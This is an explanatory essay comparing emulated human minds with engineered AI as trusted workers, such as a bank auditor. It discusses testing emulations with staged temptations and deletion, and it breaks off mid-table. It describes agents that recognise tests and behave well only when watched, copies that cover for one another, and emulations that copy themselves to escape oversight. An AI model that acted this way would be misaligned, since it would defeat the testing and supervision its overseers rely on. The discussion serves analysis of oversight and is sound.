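# Trust, predictability and legal privilege as advantages of emulated minds over engineered AI

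## What are emulated minds, and why might they keep jobs that engineered AI does better?

An emulated mind, or emulation, is a running software copy of a particular person's brain, close enough to the original to think and act as that person would. Nobody has made one. In *The Age of Em*, a book about how such minds might live and work, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) calls them "ems" and defines an em as a computing device that closely mimics the patterns of signals in a particular human brain, and so has that human's mental habits and style. Engineered AI, also called de novo AI, is software that people design and train without copying anyone's brain, such as today's language models.

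If engineered AI came to do most mental work better and more cheaply than any human mind, emulated or not, emulations would have little to offer as ordinary labour. They might still hold posts in management, oversight, law and politics if people trusted them more than engineered AI, could predict their behaviour better, or were legally required to use them. No emulation exists to observe, so the evidence consists of argument, cost estimates, surveys, current law and the history of jobs that rules have protected.

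A large bank might have two candidates for chief auditor. One is an emulation of a woman who audited banks for thirty years. The other is an engineered system that reads every transaction, misses less and costs less to run. The bank's directors, lenders and regulator will have to rely on what the auditor tells them about matters they cannot check. Would any of them have good reason to prefer the emulation?

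### From a brain to a program

Copying a person's brain differs from imitating the person. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it matches a brain's outputs by any means, and an emulation only if it produces them by running the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it has none. Similarly, a chatbot trained on the auditor's old reports would be a simulation. It might write a convincing opinion in her manner but misjudge a fraud unlike any in her files, so arguments for trusting an emulation of her do not apply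 to it.

To make an emulation, researchers would first record how neurons behave in living tissue, using electrodes or fluorescent markers that light up when a cell is active. They would then scan the brain, which destroys it. Technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each one, usually with an electron microscope. Software stitches the images together and traces every neuron through them, and people correct its errors. This produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

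Modelling turns the map into a program. An equation describes how each neuron responds to its inputs, the connectome supplies the links, and the recordings help to set the many adjustable numbers, such as how strong a connection is or how fast a cell recovers after firing. To run the model, engineers give it a real or virtual body that feeds it sights and sounds and carries out its movements. The connections must also change with experience, as they do in a living brain, because an auditor who couldn't form new memories couldn't do the job. Even a model that meets all these requirements may match the original poorly. Zanichelli and colleagues treat fidelity, the closeness of that match, as a separate quantity that researchers would have to measure.

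The owner of an emulated mind can do things with it that nobody can do with a living employee. A copy starts with exactly the same memories and habits as the original, and the two diverge from there. Hanson expects emulations to store a snapshot of themselves at least every five minutes of experienced time. He also expects the cost of running one to rise roughly in proportion to its speed, so that an hour's thinking costs about the same whether it takes an hour or a minute. He expects most emulations to be short-lived copies that do one task and then end, and he lists auditing among their uses. An emulated auditor could start a copy of itself, let the copy read a client's confidential files, and delete it once it had reported whether anything was wrong, so that nothing else in the files would leak. All this assumes that emulations are cheap, as Hanson does, but that is far from certain.

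Operators already routinely copy, save, speed up and delete engineered AI, so being software gives the emulated auditor an advantage over a living auditor but not over an engineered one. The remaining difference is in how the two produce humanlike output. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping wings, because the models produce humanlike output differently from humans. An emulation would produce it the way humans do, and the case for employing one in a position of trust has to start from that difference.

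### Where the technology stands

Complete connectomes exist only for small animals. The roundworm *C. elegans*, with about 300 neurons, has had one since 1986. In September 2026 an international consortium published the wiring of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), this is the largest whole-brain map so far, with 166,700 neurons, and it took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. Only fragments of mammal brains have been mapped at this resolution. The largest human sample is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, roughly a millionth of the brain, and people had fully checked 104 of its 16,000 or so neurons, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

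Simulating a brain from a map of its connections is harder than making the map. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems drew wide attention with a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom itself and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) acknowledges that learning, hormonal change and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, and that a handful of signals from the brain model steer leg controllers that had learned to walk separately, by imitation. The biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team responded by connecting a simulated worm's nervous system to a fly's body and training the combination to walk, which it did. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Eon's head of engineering agrees that the company's fly is not a full copy. More fly demonstrations followed the September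 map, and Mineault (2026) insists in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that no one has uploaded a fly. The map gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not their exact strength, their delays or the electrical properties of the cells.

Lifelike behaviour is weak evidence of a faithful copy, since training can produce it on top of almost any wiring, as Brunton's worm-driven fly illustrates. Directors who found the emulated auditor's conversation in character would still know little about whether the copying had worked. Comparing the model's inner activity with the living animal's is a better test, and some groups now do this. 许 (2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, describes a model shown in November that links the fly's wiring to each of its 96 leg muscles. When the researchers prompted the virtual fly to turn left or right, the neurons that adjust its gait produced patterns like those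 in living flies, and activating the same neurons made the virtual fly turn.

The most ambitious attempt at human scale was in 2024, when researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. According to Schons, the model ran at 1/120th of natural speed and covered about five minutes of brain time, with wiring guessed from an MRI scan too coarse to show individual cells. A newer project at Stanford plans to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on five years of data still to be collected, and The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes open questions about whether it is feasible or useful. Schons guesses that the first human emulation will come in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, provided that researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons. He says the date could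 be off by 20 to 50 years and the cost could be ten times higher. He expects the first emulations to be generic because they will pool data from many brains, and he gives no date for the further step of copying a particular auditor with her memories and character.

Engineered AI will very probably match human ability before emulated minds do. It is already in commercial use and improving from month to month, while Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. AI does speed up parts of that work, especially tracing neurons, but Schons doubts that these gains will multiply across all the steps, because much of the work is handling tissue, which can go only as fast as the chemistry allows. In 2016, Hanson assumed that other AI would be less than halfway to human ability when emulated minds arrived, leaving a long period of high demand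 for their labour. That now looks much less plausible. Engineered auditors, for example, would probably have been in use for years before an emulated one was available, so the emulation would need some advantage other than being the only capable software.

### Hanson's argument from fit

Hanson's *Can Human-Like Software Win?*, a blog post built around two informal Twitter polls he ran in August 2017, gives a reason to think that human minds might still compete. He argues that much of the apparent superiority of machines comes from hardware, because the software in human heads runs only on brains, which hardly improve, while other software runs on hardware that improves fast. If both ran on the same hardware, the contest would depend on which kind of software does each task better. That depends partly on past investment, both in the software itself and in everything around it. Familiar software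 benefits from decades of work fitting it to computers, while human software benefits from being well matched to language, firms, law and government, which developed around human minds.

Hanson also lists the reasons other people give for expecting human-like software to lose. Its rivals could be free of human biases, scale better, remember more reliably and communicate better over wider scopes. They could also be easier to understand, control and modify, and more directly based on formal theories of learning, decision, computation and organisation. He replies that the poll answers do not fit these reasons. Only a quarter of respondents expected human-like software to lose badly in a straight contest with familiar kinds of software. Most expected wholly new categories of software to appear and win. Hanson says the listed reasons give a new category no edge over familiar software, and that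 a new category would start with less investment behind it. He concludes that people believe in change generally and have no specific case against human minds.

The polls show only what Hanson's followers thought in 2017, and part of the argument from fit has weakened since. Language models trained on vast amounts of human writing fit human language well without emulating a brain. Firms are now reorganizing work around these models, so emulated minds' advantage in fitting into firms is shrinking too. The advantage may last longer in law and government, where it depends partly on rules about who may sign, testify or hold office, because better software does not by itself change those rules.

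Two of the listed disadvantages matter more for an auditor than for most workers. If engineered software is easier to understand, the bank's regulator may find the engineered candidate more predictable. If it is easier to modify, its owners can repair a faulty auditor, but a dishonest manager can also tamper with one. Hanson was writing about productivity and did not pursue either point.

### The argument for emulations in positions of trust

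The case for the emulated auditor needs more than Hanson's premise. Set out in full, it has four steps:

1. Some roles need trust more than they need efficiency.
2. Emulations are more trustworthy than engineered AI, or more predictable, or the law favours them.
3. This difference is worth more than the extra cost of an emulation.
4. The advantage survives competition.

The first step is the easiest to accept. An audit has value because outsiders can rely on it, so an auditor that catches a few more errors but might hide a large one for a friend is a poor choice. This does not yet favor emulations, since a sufficiently reliable engineered auditor would also meet the requirement.

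The second step contains three claims, each of which can be true without the others. Trusting an agent means being willing to depend on it even though it could harm you, and the agent is trustworthy if that reliance is justified. Lenders might trust the emulation because it has the name and manner of a woman they knew, even if it is not trustworthy. An agent is predictable to the extent that an observer can tell in advance what it will do, including where it will fail, so a habitual thief can be quite predictable without being trustworthy. Legal favour requires neither trust nor predictability. If a statute allows only human beings to sign as auditors, and a court counts the emulation as human, the emulation gets the job even if the engineered system is better in every other respect.

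Sceptics who expect emulations to matter little in the transition to advanced AI still allow that four properties could set an emulation apart: it is a specific person, whose identity and expertise carry over; it has human values by construction; its cognitive abilities and limits are known and bounded; and people may trust it for social or political reasons unrelated to its technical merits. The sceptics give little weight to the last two, partly because they think engineers could more easily build predictable limits into a new system than inherit them from a brain. The first two depend on how faithful the copy is, and the virtual flies give some idea of how hard it would be to know that a copy had succeeded.

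The emulation is at a large disadvantage on the third step, since by Schons's estimate a human-scale model would need about 20,000 graphics processors even with the simplest neurons. The fourth step concerns what happens after the appointment. A rival bank may hire the engineered auditor and pass on the savings, a neighbouring country may relax its rules, and engineered systems may earn trust through years of good service. Competition could also change the emulation. A reader commenting on Hanson's post predicts that employers would remove whatever a job does not need, such as a help-line worker's capacity to take offence, and that people would soon stop seeing the result as really human. An auditor trimmed this way to save computing time might lose the traits the bank chose it for.

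A bank choosing between an emulated auditor and engineered AI also has a third option, a living auditor who uses engineered AI as a tool. She is indisputably human, existing law already covers her, and she doesn't depend on a scan having gone well. Unlike her, an emulation could work in a hundred branches at once, or read a secret file and then cease to exist. The emulation would be the natural choice only if the bank needed both her character and those abilities in the same job.

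## Would an emulated person have motives that others could rely on?

The case for trusting an emulated auditor starts with our rough knowledge of what people want. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with the researcher Carl Shulman, Salamon calls emulations a "relatively known quantity" compared with engineered AI. An emulation begins with the scanned person's values, which other people recognise, while an engineered mind has no such starting point. Salamon argues that values differ starkly even across the animal kingdom, and that the space of values a designed mind could have seems far larger. Most ways of changing the world on a large scale would kill us, so the designers of a powerful system have to give it values from a very small part of that space.

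Because emulations would be more or less like humans, Salamon expects that people could build more of the safeguards before the technology arrived. Auditing, for example, already has rules against human weakness, such as rotating partners so that they don't grow too close to a client and barring them from owning its shares. An engineered AI auditor would have no friends at the client and no savings to invest, so those rules would do little about whatever might make it misbehave.

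Salamon's contrast is weaker for systems that developers train on human writing and then reward for serving users, because the goals of such systems are not drawn at random from all possible goals. Observers still can't infer a system's goals from its good behaviour, since a system with quite different aims might behave well for as long as that served those aims. Humans can do this too, and Salamon admits that human values have downsides, illustrating the point with a picture of marching soldiers.

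### Human desires and other people's interests

Roger Dearnaley's essay *3. Uploading* argues that having human values doesn't make someone trustworthy. A person with human desires wants things for themselves and their relatives, whereas a person aligned with others wants what is good for those others. Dearnaley thinks such alignment is so unusual among humans that it has a special name, love. Joseph Stalin had human desires, and very few autocrats have served the well-being of their citizens. Locks and police forces exist because ordinary people can't count on one another's goodwill either. Dearnaley grants that most people have a conscience and a sense of fairness, which makes them less dangerous than a machine pursuing some arbitrary goal. But a fully aligned agent, in his sense, would have no self-interest and would preserve itself only to go on helping, a standard that even extremely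 good parents don't meet.

A bank can rely on auditors who have mortgages and ambitions, because they do honest work partly from professional pride and partly for fear of losing their licence or their freedom if they commit fraud. Dearnaley accepts that legal systems keep people of ordinary ability more or less in check, but he is more worried about people who gain the abilities of software. Emulations that could speed up, copy and improve themselves might escape control by anyone slower, and since emulations would not be aligned with each other either, the most ruthless could end up ruling the rest. He considers uploading without aligned AI more dangerous than AI without uploading, and he wants a well-aligned AI, smarter than any emulation, to enforce the law on them. On that view, the bank should trust a well-aligned AI more than an emulated auditor, and the auditor would need such an AI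 as its supervisor.

The objection has less force against a single emulation that runs at human speed inside the bank's computers and cannot copy herself, because she is close to being an ordinary employee. But some of the usual deterrents fail once the bank uses the abilities that make an emulation worth having, such as copying. A copy that will end within the hour has no career to lose and no reason to fear prison. It can't spend a bribe, but it might accept one for another copy or the original's family. The bank would have to rely heavily on the character of the person it had scanned.

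### Who would volunteer?

A scanning programme that depended on volunteers might attract the wrong people. Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues looked for signs of this in *The dark path to eternal life* (2021), a study of 1,007 English-speaking adults recruited through Prolific, an online survey service. They filled in a personality questionnaire, judged twelve moral dilemmas and then read a story set in 2050, in which a neuroscientist injects himself with tiny machines that replace his brain cells one by one, until his mind runs on a computer and his body collapses to the floor. The participants then answered nine questions about how far they approved of what he had done.

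Approval rose weakly with Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for calculated gain. The correlation was 0.18, so differences in Machiavellianism account for only about 3% of the variation in approval. The correlation was 0.15 for psychopathy and practically zero for narcissism. Sensitivity to sexual disgust was a better predictor, with a correlation of −0.32, meaning that more easily disgusted people tended to approve less. The researchers had registered a prediction about psychopathy before collecting the data, but that link was weak and lost statistical significance when they simplified their model. The Machiavellianism result came from a later exploratory analysis, although it held when they added the other two traits.

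Even if the volunteers were exactly the most approving tenth of people, they would be only modestly more Machiavellian than average. If approval and Machiavellianism scores both followed a bell curve, the volunteers' average Machiavellianism would be about 0.3 standard deviations above the general average, so the two groups would overlap heavily.

The participants judged a fictional man's decision. Nobody asked whether they wanted a scan themselves or observed how they behaved when others depended on them. The story may also have skewed the result, because the scientist skips the permits required for human experiments on the grounds that they would take too long. Some of the approval could reflect a relaxed attitude to rules rather than any special interest in uploading.

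Traits with no obvious bearing on honesty predict approval of uploading about as well as Machiavellianism does. According to *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload*, an online summary of four earlier studies by Laakasuo's group with 952 participants, people familiar with science fiction approve more, and older people condemn uploading more than younger ones. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023) uses the same 1,007 people as the Machiavellianism study, so it is not an independent check on that study. Participants who expected no afterlife gave an average approval of 4.58 out of 7, against 3.91 for believers. Those who felt more strongly that their lives matter in the grand scheme of things tended to approve less. That correlation, −0.19, was about as strong as the positive one for Machiavellianism.

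The bank should still screen its candidates. *Does the dark triad predict intention to commit corrupt acts?* cites a meta-analysis linking all three dark traits to counterproductive behaviour at work, and studies linking such traits to corrupt intentions. Screening would also be easier than in ordinary hiring, because a bank with a hundred branches could copy one honest auditor instead of having to find a hundred.

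### Shulman's remedy: test, copy and delete

Choosing the right person does not settle how she would behave as software. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes a method for finding out, one that no employer of living people has ever had. The paper is about "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, but an owner could apply the method to any emulation that accepted it.

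The owner first saves a snapshot of the auditor so that every copy starts with the same motives and loyalties. Testers then give copies psychological tests and put them in staged situations. One copy discovers that an old friend at the client has hidden a loss, another receives an anonymous offer of money, and a third finds a way to send herself out of the bank's computers. No copy remembers the others' trials, so only the testers learn from one trial to the next. They also inspect the running software for evidence of her loyalties, in case her thoughts don't match her conduct.

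If the copies pass, the owner can start as many more from the same state as it needs. Each will change with experience, just as an auditor who spends years with a client may come to like its managers. The owner therefore lets each copy work for a limited time, deletes it before its values can drift far, and replaces it with a fresh one.

Shulman thinks some people would agree to this. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer leaned towards the view that the person dies. Someone who believes the person survives might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening out. Others might accept deletion for the sake of a cause, as a soldier accepts death.

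Frequent deletion suits a quick look at a secret file better than a long audit, where the auditor must remember what she has found. Shulman suggests taking a new snapshot once a copy has learned what the job requires. But after three months with the client, an auditor is in a new state that the old tests do not strictly cover. The bank would have to test her again or tolerate some drift. It could also have each copy leave notes for the next, though notes can pass on a grudge or a misplaced loyalty along with the evidence.

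A reader of Dearnaley's essay suggests editing the saved state if it fails, arguing that researchers with full access to an emulated brain could probably align it better than they could a relatively unknown artificial network. The reader admits that this would be dystopian. It would also remove the emulation's main advantage, because people could no longer rely on what they knew about a heavily edited auditor. Salamon warns that edited brains could quickly become inhuman.

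Shulman describes copies that are loyal to their group's own aims, which may differ from the bank's. A hundred branch auditors copied from one saved state might cover for one another more readily than a hundred strangers would. His proposal for policing treaties avoids this problem by combining copies of different emulations. Two countries that distrust each other agree to restrict a dangerous technology, and each contributes copies of an emulation it trusts to joint inspection teams. The teams run inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering, and all members receive the same sensory feeds. Each member can independently alert the outside world to a violation. Messages must be public, and they must be short to prevent the use of codes. The teams regularly return to their saved states, so a country can let them in without fearing that they will carry off its secrets.

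Each state has to trust its own inspectors and the program that houses them, but not the other state's inspectors. A regulator and a bank could run a joint audit the same way, and it would depend much less on each emulation's character than an audit by a single emulation would. Two engineered systems could fill the same roles if each side trusted the one it had supplied.

Hanson doubts that anyone would need so much shared loyalty. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, his reply to the 2010 paper, he observes that successful species and organisations enforce common values within a team or a firm, but achieve much less on a larger scale. Running everything from one central emulation would slow innovation, because copies adapt to different tasks and there may be no way to merge what they have learned. Evolution and culture have already fitted human minds to loyal teams, so selecting for still greater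 loyalty might make them less mentally agile. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade would deliver most of the gains that Shulman expects from shared values, especially as copies could agree to the terms of their lives before they existed.

Hanson's argument is persuasive for work that a customer can inspect. It is less persuasive for the bank, because a contract is hard to enforce when the people relying on the work cannot check it. Some version of Shulman's testing would therefore remain attractive even if superorganisms never formed.

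Shulman later acknowledged that the first emulations might be hard to trust. In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* (2012), he imagines them as something like brain-damaged amnesiacs whom developers have gradually altered to improve their work. A company that waited for better ones would risk falling behind its competitors. He argues that the untrusted emulations could speed up research into trustworthy ones if humans supervised them closely, although the supervision would slow the research.

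### What a clean record proves

Testers might stage 10,000 temptations and see no betrayals. If the auditor's true chance of betrayal in each situation is *p*, and the *n* tests are independent of one another, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get an upper limit on *p*, the testers find the value at which a clean record would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

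The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. After 10,000 clean tests, the testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.03%, or about one betrayal in 3,300 situations. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives exact numbers for some common targets: 29 clean tests bound the rate below 10%, 299 below 1%, and 2,995 below 0.1%.

Whether 0.03% is low enough depends on how often temptation arises. If all the auditor's copies together met 100,000 real temptations, the limit would still allow for 30 betrayals. Much lower limits soon become impractical to establish by sampling alone. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing in this way that a program fails less than once in a billion runs takes about three billion runs without a failure. If each staged temptation took an hour of the auditor's time, 10,000 would take her about fourteen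 months, and three billion more than 340,000 years. Copies could share the work, but the bank would still have to pay for the computing.

Screening many candidates also requires a longer record. A person who would betray the bank in 0.03% of situations has a 5% chance of passing 10,000 tests. If a thousand such people took the tests, about fifty would pass.

The formula also requires independent tests, and copies of one person are not independent of each other. If the software has no random element, identical copies in identical scenes will do exactly the same thing, so running 10,000 copies through one scene amounts to a single test. The testers need 10,000 different scenes, chosen at random from the kinds she will meet at work, and someone has to invent them.

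Shared flaws matter even more once the copies are working. Banks often have two people check the same accounts because both are unlikely to be corrupt at once. If each independently hid 0.03% of frauds, both would hide the same fraud only about nine times in 100 million. *R-BED* warns against assuming independence without evidence, and notes that in the worst case the chance of both controls failing equals the smaller of the two failure rates. For two copies of the same auditor, that could be 0.03%, more than 3,000 times higher than if they were independent. A bribe that worked on one copy might work in all hundred branches at once.

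The inference also fails if the auditor recognises the tests. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, point out that a prisoner can have strong reasons to behave well without sharing the prison's aims. An emulation that suspects a test can likewise behave well to win release. The auditor would probably suspect one, because she would remember a world in which people discussed testing emulations. Her suspicion could help the bank, since someone who can never rule out a test may stay honest on the job, and Bradley and Saad mention such uncertainty as a possible safeguard. But if she can reliably tell tests from real work, her clean record will be evidence only of how she behaves when she thinks someone is watching.

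Even a sincere auditor may behave differently in circumstances that the tests did not cover. The 3/*n* rule holds for situations drawn from the same mix as the tests, and the calculation of three billion runs assumes that the testers know this mix exactly. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes assigning test cases to classes of operating conditions, which would help testers notice when they had covered small bribes thoroughly and threats hardly at all. It would not help with conditions that nobody had listed, such as the auditor learning that reporting a loss would bankrupt the bank and end every copy of her.

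All these methods are available for engineered AI, and people developed several of them for that purpose. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), for example, describes how to keep testing until the chance of a new kind of failure falls below a chosen threshold. Ten thousand clean tests of an engineered auditor would support the same 0.03% limit, with the same weaknesses.

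The emulation's advantage therefore has to come from evidence outside the tests. The woman the bank scanned had faced real temptations for thirty years, with no reason to think they were staged. People also have long experience of how someone with such a record behaves when something unexpected happens. This gives some reason to expect her honesty to carry over to situations the testers never imagined. That reason weakens as the copy's life becomes less like hers. She never worked a shift that would end in her deletion, for example. Poor copying or tampering could remove the reason altogether.

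### The moral cost of testing a person

Shulman's procedure involves deceiving copies, reading their minds and ending them. Salamon concedes that moral objections might prevent people from using emulations this way. Bradley and Saad set out the objections through Emma, an imaginary emulation whom a fictional company, OpenMind, creates around 2080. Emma is a composite of brain scans from thousands of volunteers. She is barely coherent at first and passes through states resembling dreams or psychosis. She thinks clearly only after the equivalent of millions of years of processing.

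OpenMind then tries to make her safe. It tricks her into believing that she has escaped and gives her apparent chances to copy herself, change her own goals or exterminate her enemies. When she makes the wrong choice, the company erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tries again. It also puts her through social exclusion, betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals change. Customers get limited access to her after this stage, which lasts about ten million years of her own time but just under two calendar years.

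Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in this treatment. Four closely match ways of testing and correcting an emulation: staging scenes deceives Emma, inspecting her thoughts is surveillance, adjusting her amounts to brainwashing, and deleting a copy destroys a person. The other six are creating her for such a purpose, making her suffer, exploiting her labour, confining her, stunting her abilities and denying her any political voice. Shulman's method in its simplest form is milder, because an owner who can find a trustworthy saved state need not reshape an untrustworthy one, but it still depends on deception, surveillance and deletion.

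Bradley and Saad argue that OpenMind could not make up for the harm by giving Emma plenty of pleasure, because a favour to someone does not cancel a theft from her, and happiness for later copies does nothing for those the company has already deleted. They also reject the excuse that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise get there first. If every company reasoned like that, together they would create the race they feared.

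Consent is a more promising defence for the auditor than for Emma. Emma could not agree in advance to the process that formed her, and any later agreement would be a product of that process. The auditor is an adult who could study the procedure before her scan and accept it, much as employees accept surprise checks. Each copy would wake up remembering that she had agreed. But the more precisely the bank explained the tests, the better her copies could recognise them. A copy might also change her mind halfway through a shift and ask to go on living. The bank would then have to either keep an auditor whose values had begun to drift or rely on consent that she could not withdraw.

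The problem remains even if we doubt that emulations are conscious. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to put the probability that Emma is conscious and has moral interests at 50% or more. They add that the process would need a justification even at a 1% probability that her interests are comparable to a human's, given how many copies it involves and how long they live. They extend the argument to engineered AI with a second character, Antony, an advanced successor to present systems who shows plausible signs of consciousness. His mind is less like ours than Emma's is, so it is harder to be confident that he has interests at all, but also harder to rule out kinds of harm that humans cannot imagine. They do not claim that every engineered system would deserve such concern. An engineered auditor might clearly lack moral status, in which case its owner could test and delete it freely.

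An emulation is unlikely to offer that freedom. A closer copy of the woman would give the bank better reason to rely on her character, but it would also give her a stronger claim to be spared the tests that would confirm it. Bradley and Saad suggest legal protections for AI systems that merit moral consideration. A law that gave emulations the protections of a living employee would probably forbid the bank to read the auditor's thoughts in secret or delete her at the end of the day. The bank might instead pause and store old copies, but Bradley and Saad ask what would ensure that nobody eventually destroyed the backups. Without those methods, the bank would have to judge the emulated auditor much as it judges a living one, by her record and references and under ordinary supervision, while it continued to test and reset the engineered AI.

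## Are an emulation's mistakes easier to foresee than an engineered AI's?

A bank that supervises an emulated auditor much as it would a living one needs a rough idea of what mistakes she will make. People spend their lives learning how other people fail, so an emulation's mistakes seem easier to foresee than an engineered system's. How much easier depends on what "predictable" means.

It can mean that the auditor is seldom wrong. It can mean that observers can foresee her errors, so her directors know which accounts she is likely to misjudge before she opens them. Or it can mean that institutions can absorb her errors, because a second signature, an appeal or an insurance policy catches a mistake nobody foresaw or limits the damage.

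An auditor who makes fewer mistakes can be harder to delegate to if nobody can foresee where they will occur. Suppose the emulation examines 1,000 accounts and gets 40 wrong, all of them among the 100 that hold complicated derivatives. Her colleagues know this weakness, so the bank sends those 100 accounts to a specialist. If the specialist makes no mistakes, no errors remain. The engineered auditor gets only 10 accounts wrong, but they follow no visible pattern. A specialist with time to recheck 100 accounts would have to pick them at random, finding one error on average and leaving nine. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), engineers in aviation and nuclear power also prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably.

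Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, put the point mathematically. They score a model *f* by its performance on the work that people actually give it:

score = Σ h(x|f) · t(x, f(x))

Here t is 1 if the model answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and h(x|f) is the share of the model's work that consists of question x. A better model raises t, but it may also change h, because people may start using it for questions it gets wrong. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic, and its users soon learn to ask it for nothing else. Another can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Its users assume it can do all mathematics, so they give it all three kinds of problem and get more wrong answers than the users of the weaker model.

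### How people guess what an AI can do

Vafa and colleagues also measured how people form such expectations. Participants in an online survey estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, covering 79 kinds of task from law to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, nobody revised their estimate, so later rounds concentrated on pairs where people were likely to do so.

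The researchers used these data to train a small language model to predict people's revisions, then used its predictions to rate eight larger models by how well their performance matched what people would expect. For users willing to rely on a model when they thought it more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 scored best, with 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. For users who wanted to be 99% sure, a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, and GPT-4 scored worst, with 0.379. Alpaca, a much smaller model that had scored worst at the 50% threshold, scored best at 99%, with 0.392. The gap at 99% is small, the expectations are a model's estimates, and all eight systems are long out of date. The result is useful mainly as an early demonstration that a more capable model can be harder to delegate to when mistakes are serious.

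One explanation, from *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024), is that people assume whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI. The two economists gave ChatGPT 414 school mathematics problems, and it solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for people. How hard people found a problem didn't predict whether ChatGPT would solve it, but participants expected it to do worse on the harder ones. They expected the same of other people, and Raux told the podcast Colloquy that their expectations of humans were fairly accurate and their expectations of AI much less so.

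Humanlike presentation led more people to rely on an AI too much. In a further experiment, participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI, and learned the result each time. The AI solved 66% of both the hard and the easy problems, while people solved 23% of the hard ones and 78% of the easy ones, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard ones. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem, compared with 15% when it was presented as a black box. An engineered auditor with a warm voice and a human name might therefore be harder to use well than one that looked like a machine.

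The more recent *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) directly compares people's predictions about AI with their predictions about other people. In the study, 300 Americans predicted how GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf in a set of economic games, and a second group of 300 predicted other people's choices. The table gives averages for four of the games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

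| Game | People's choice | Prediction for people | GPT-4o's choice | Prediction for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 20 | 24 | 49 | 32 |
| Tokens staked on a risky bet, out of 100 | 31 | 33 | 12 | 36 |
| Guess at two-thirds of the average guess, from 0 to 100 | 49 | 49 | 24 | 49 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 55% | 56% | 10% | 51% |

People predicted one another's average choices accurately but GPT-4o's poorly, and those with more experience of AI did no better. This is good evidence that an emulation would start out more predictable than an engineered AI, but it concerns only averages. Individual gifts to the stranger varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 23 tokens, which was larger than the average gift. The directors could therefore predict little about one particular auditor from what people generally do. They would have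 to rely on what her colleagues had learned about her over thirty years, which applies to the emulation only if the copy is faithful.

He and colleagues also show that improving an AI can hurt a user who underestimates its errors. Suppose losses grow with the square of the error, and a user who decides without studying the matter loses 1 on average. The AI's choices are off by 2.1, but the user sees only half that error, expects a loss of 1.05², or 1.10, and so keeps the decision. Developers then reduce the AI's error to 1.9. The user now expects a loss of 0.95², or 0.90, and lets the AI decide. The actual loss is 1.9², or 3.61, compared with an average of 1 before the AI improved.

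Not all the evidence favours humanlike errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans an AI tool that drew diagrams and got one, three or five out of ten wrong. For some participants the errors fell on the simplest diagrams, and for others on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, earning 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. But people who had seen it fail on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, against 25 cents for those who had seen it fail on hard ones, a difference that could well be due to chance. Only people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid clearly less when the errors were on easy diagrams, and they did so after five errors.

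Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can work with an unfamiliar pattern of errors if it is easy to learn. For example, people know what a calculator can and cannot do, even though it is nothing like a person. On this view, a bank has less to learn about an emulated auditor because her pattern of errors is already familiar. That advantage would shrink if the engineered auditor's maker could explain clearly and accurately where it fails.

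### Failings that institutions already expect

Audit firms and regulators have built safeguards against the usual human mistakes, so they don't need to foresee each one. Most of these safeguards would still apply to an emulation, but some would work only if a bank avoided using copies of the same person.

| Failing | Safeguard for living auditors | What changes with an emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Limits on hours, compulsory leave | The owner can restart a rested copy |
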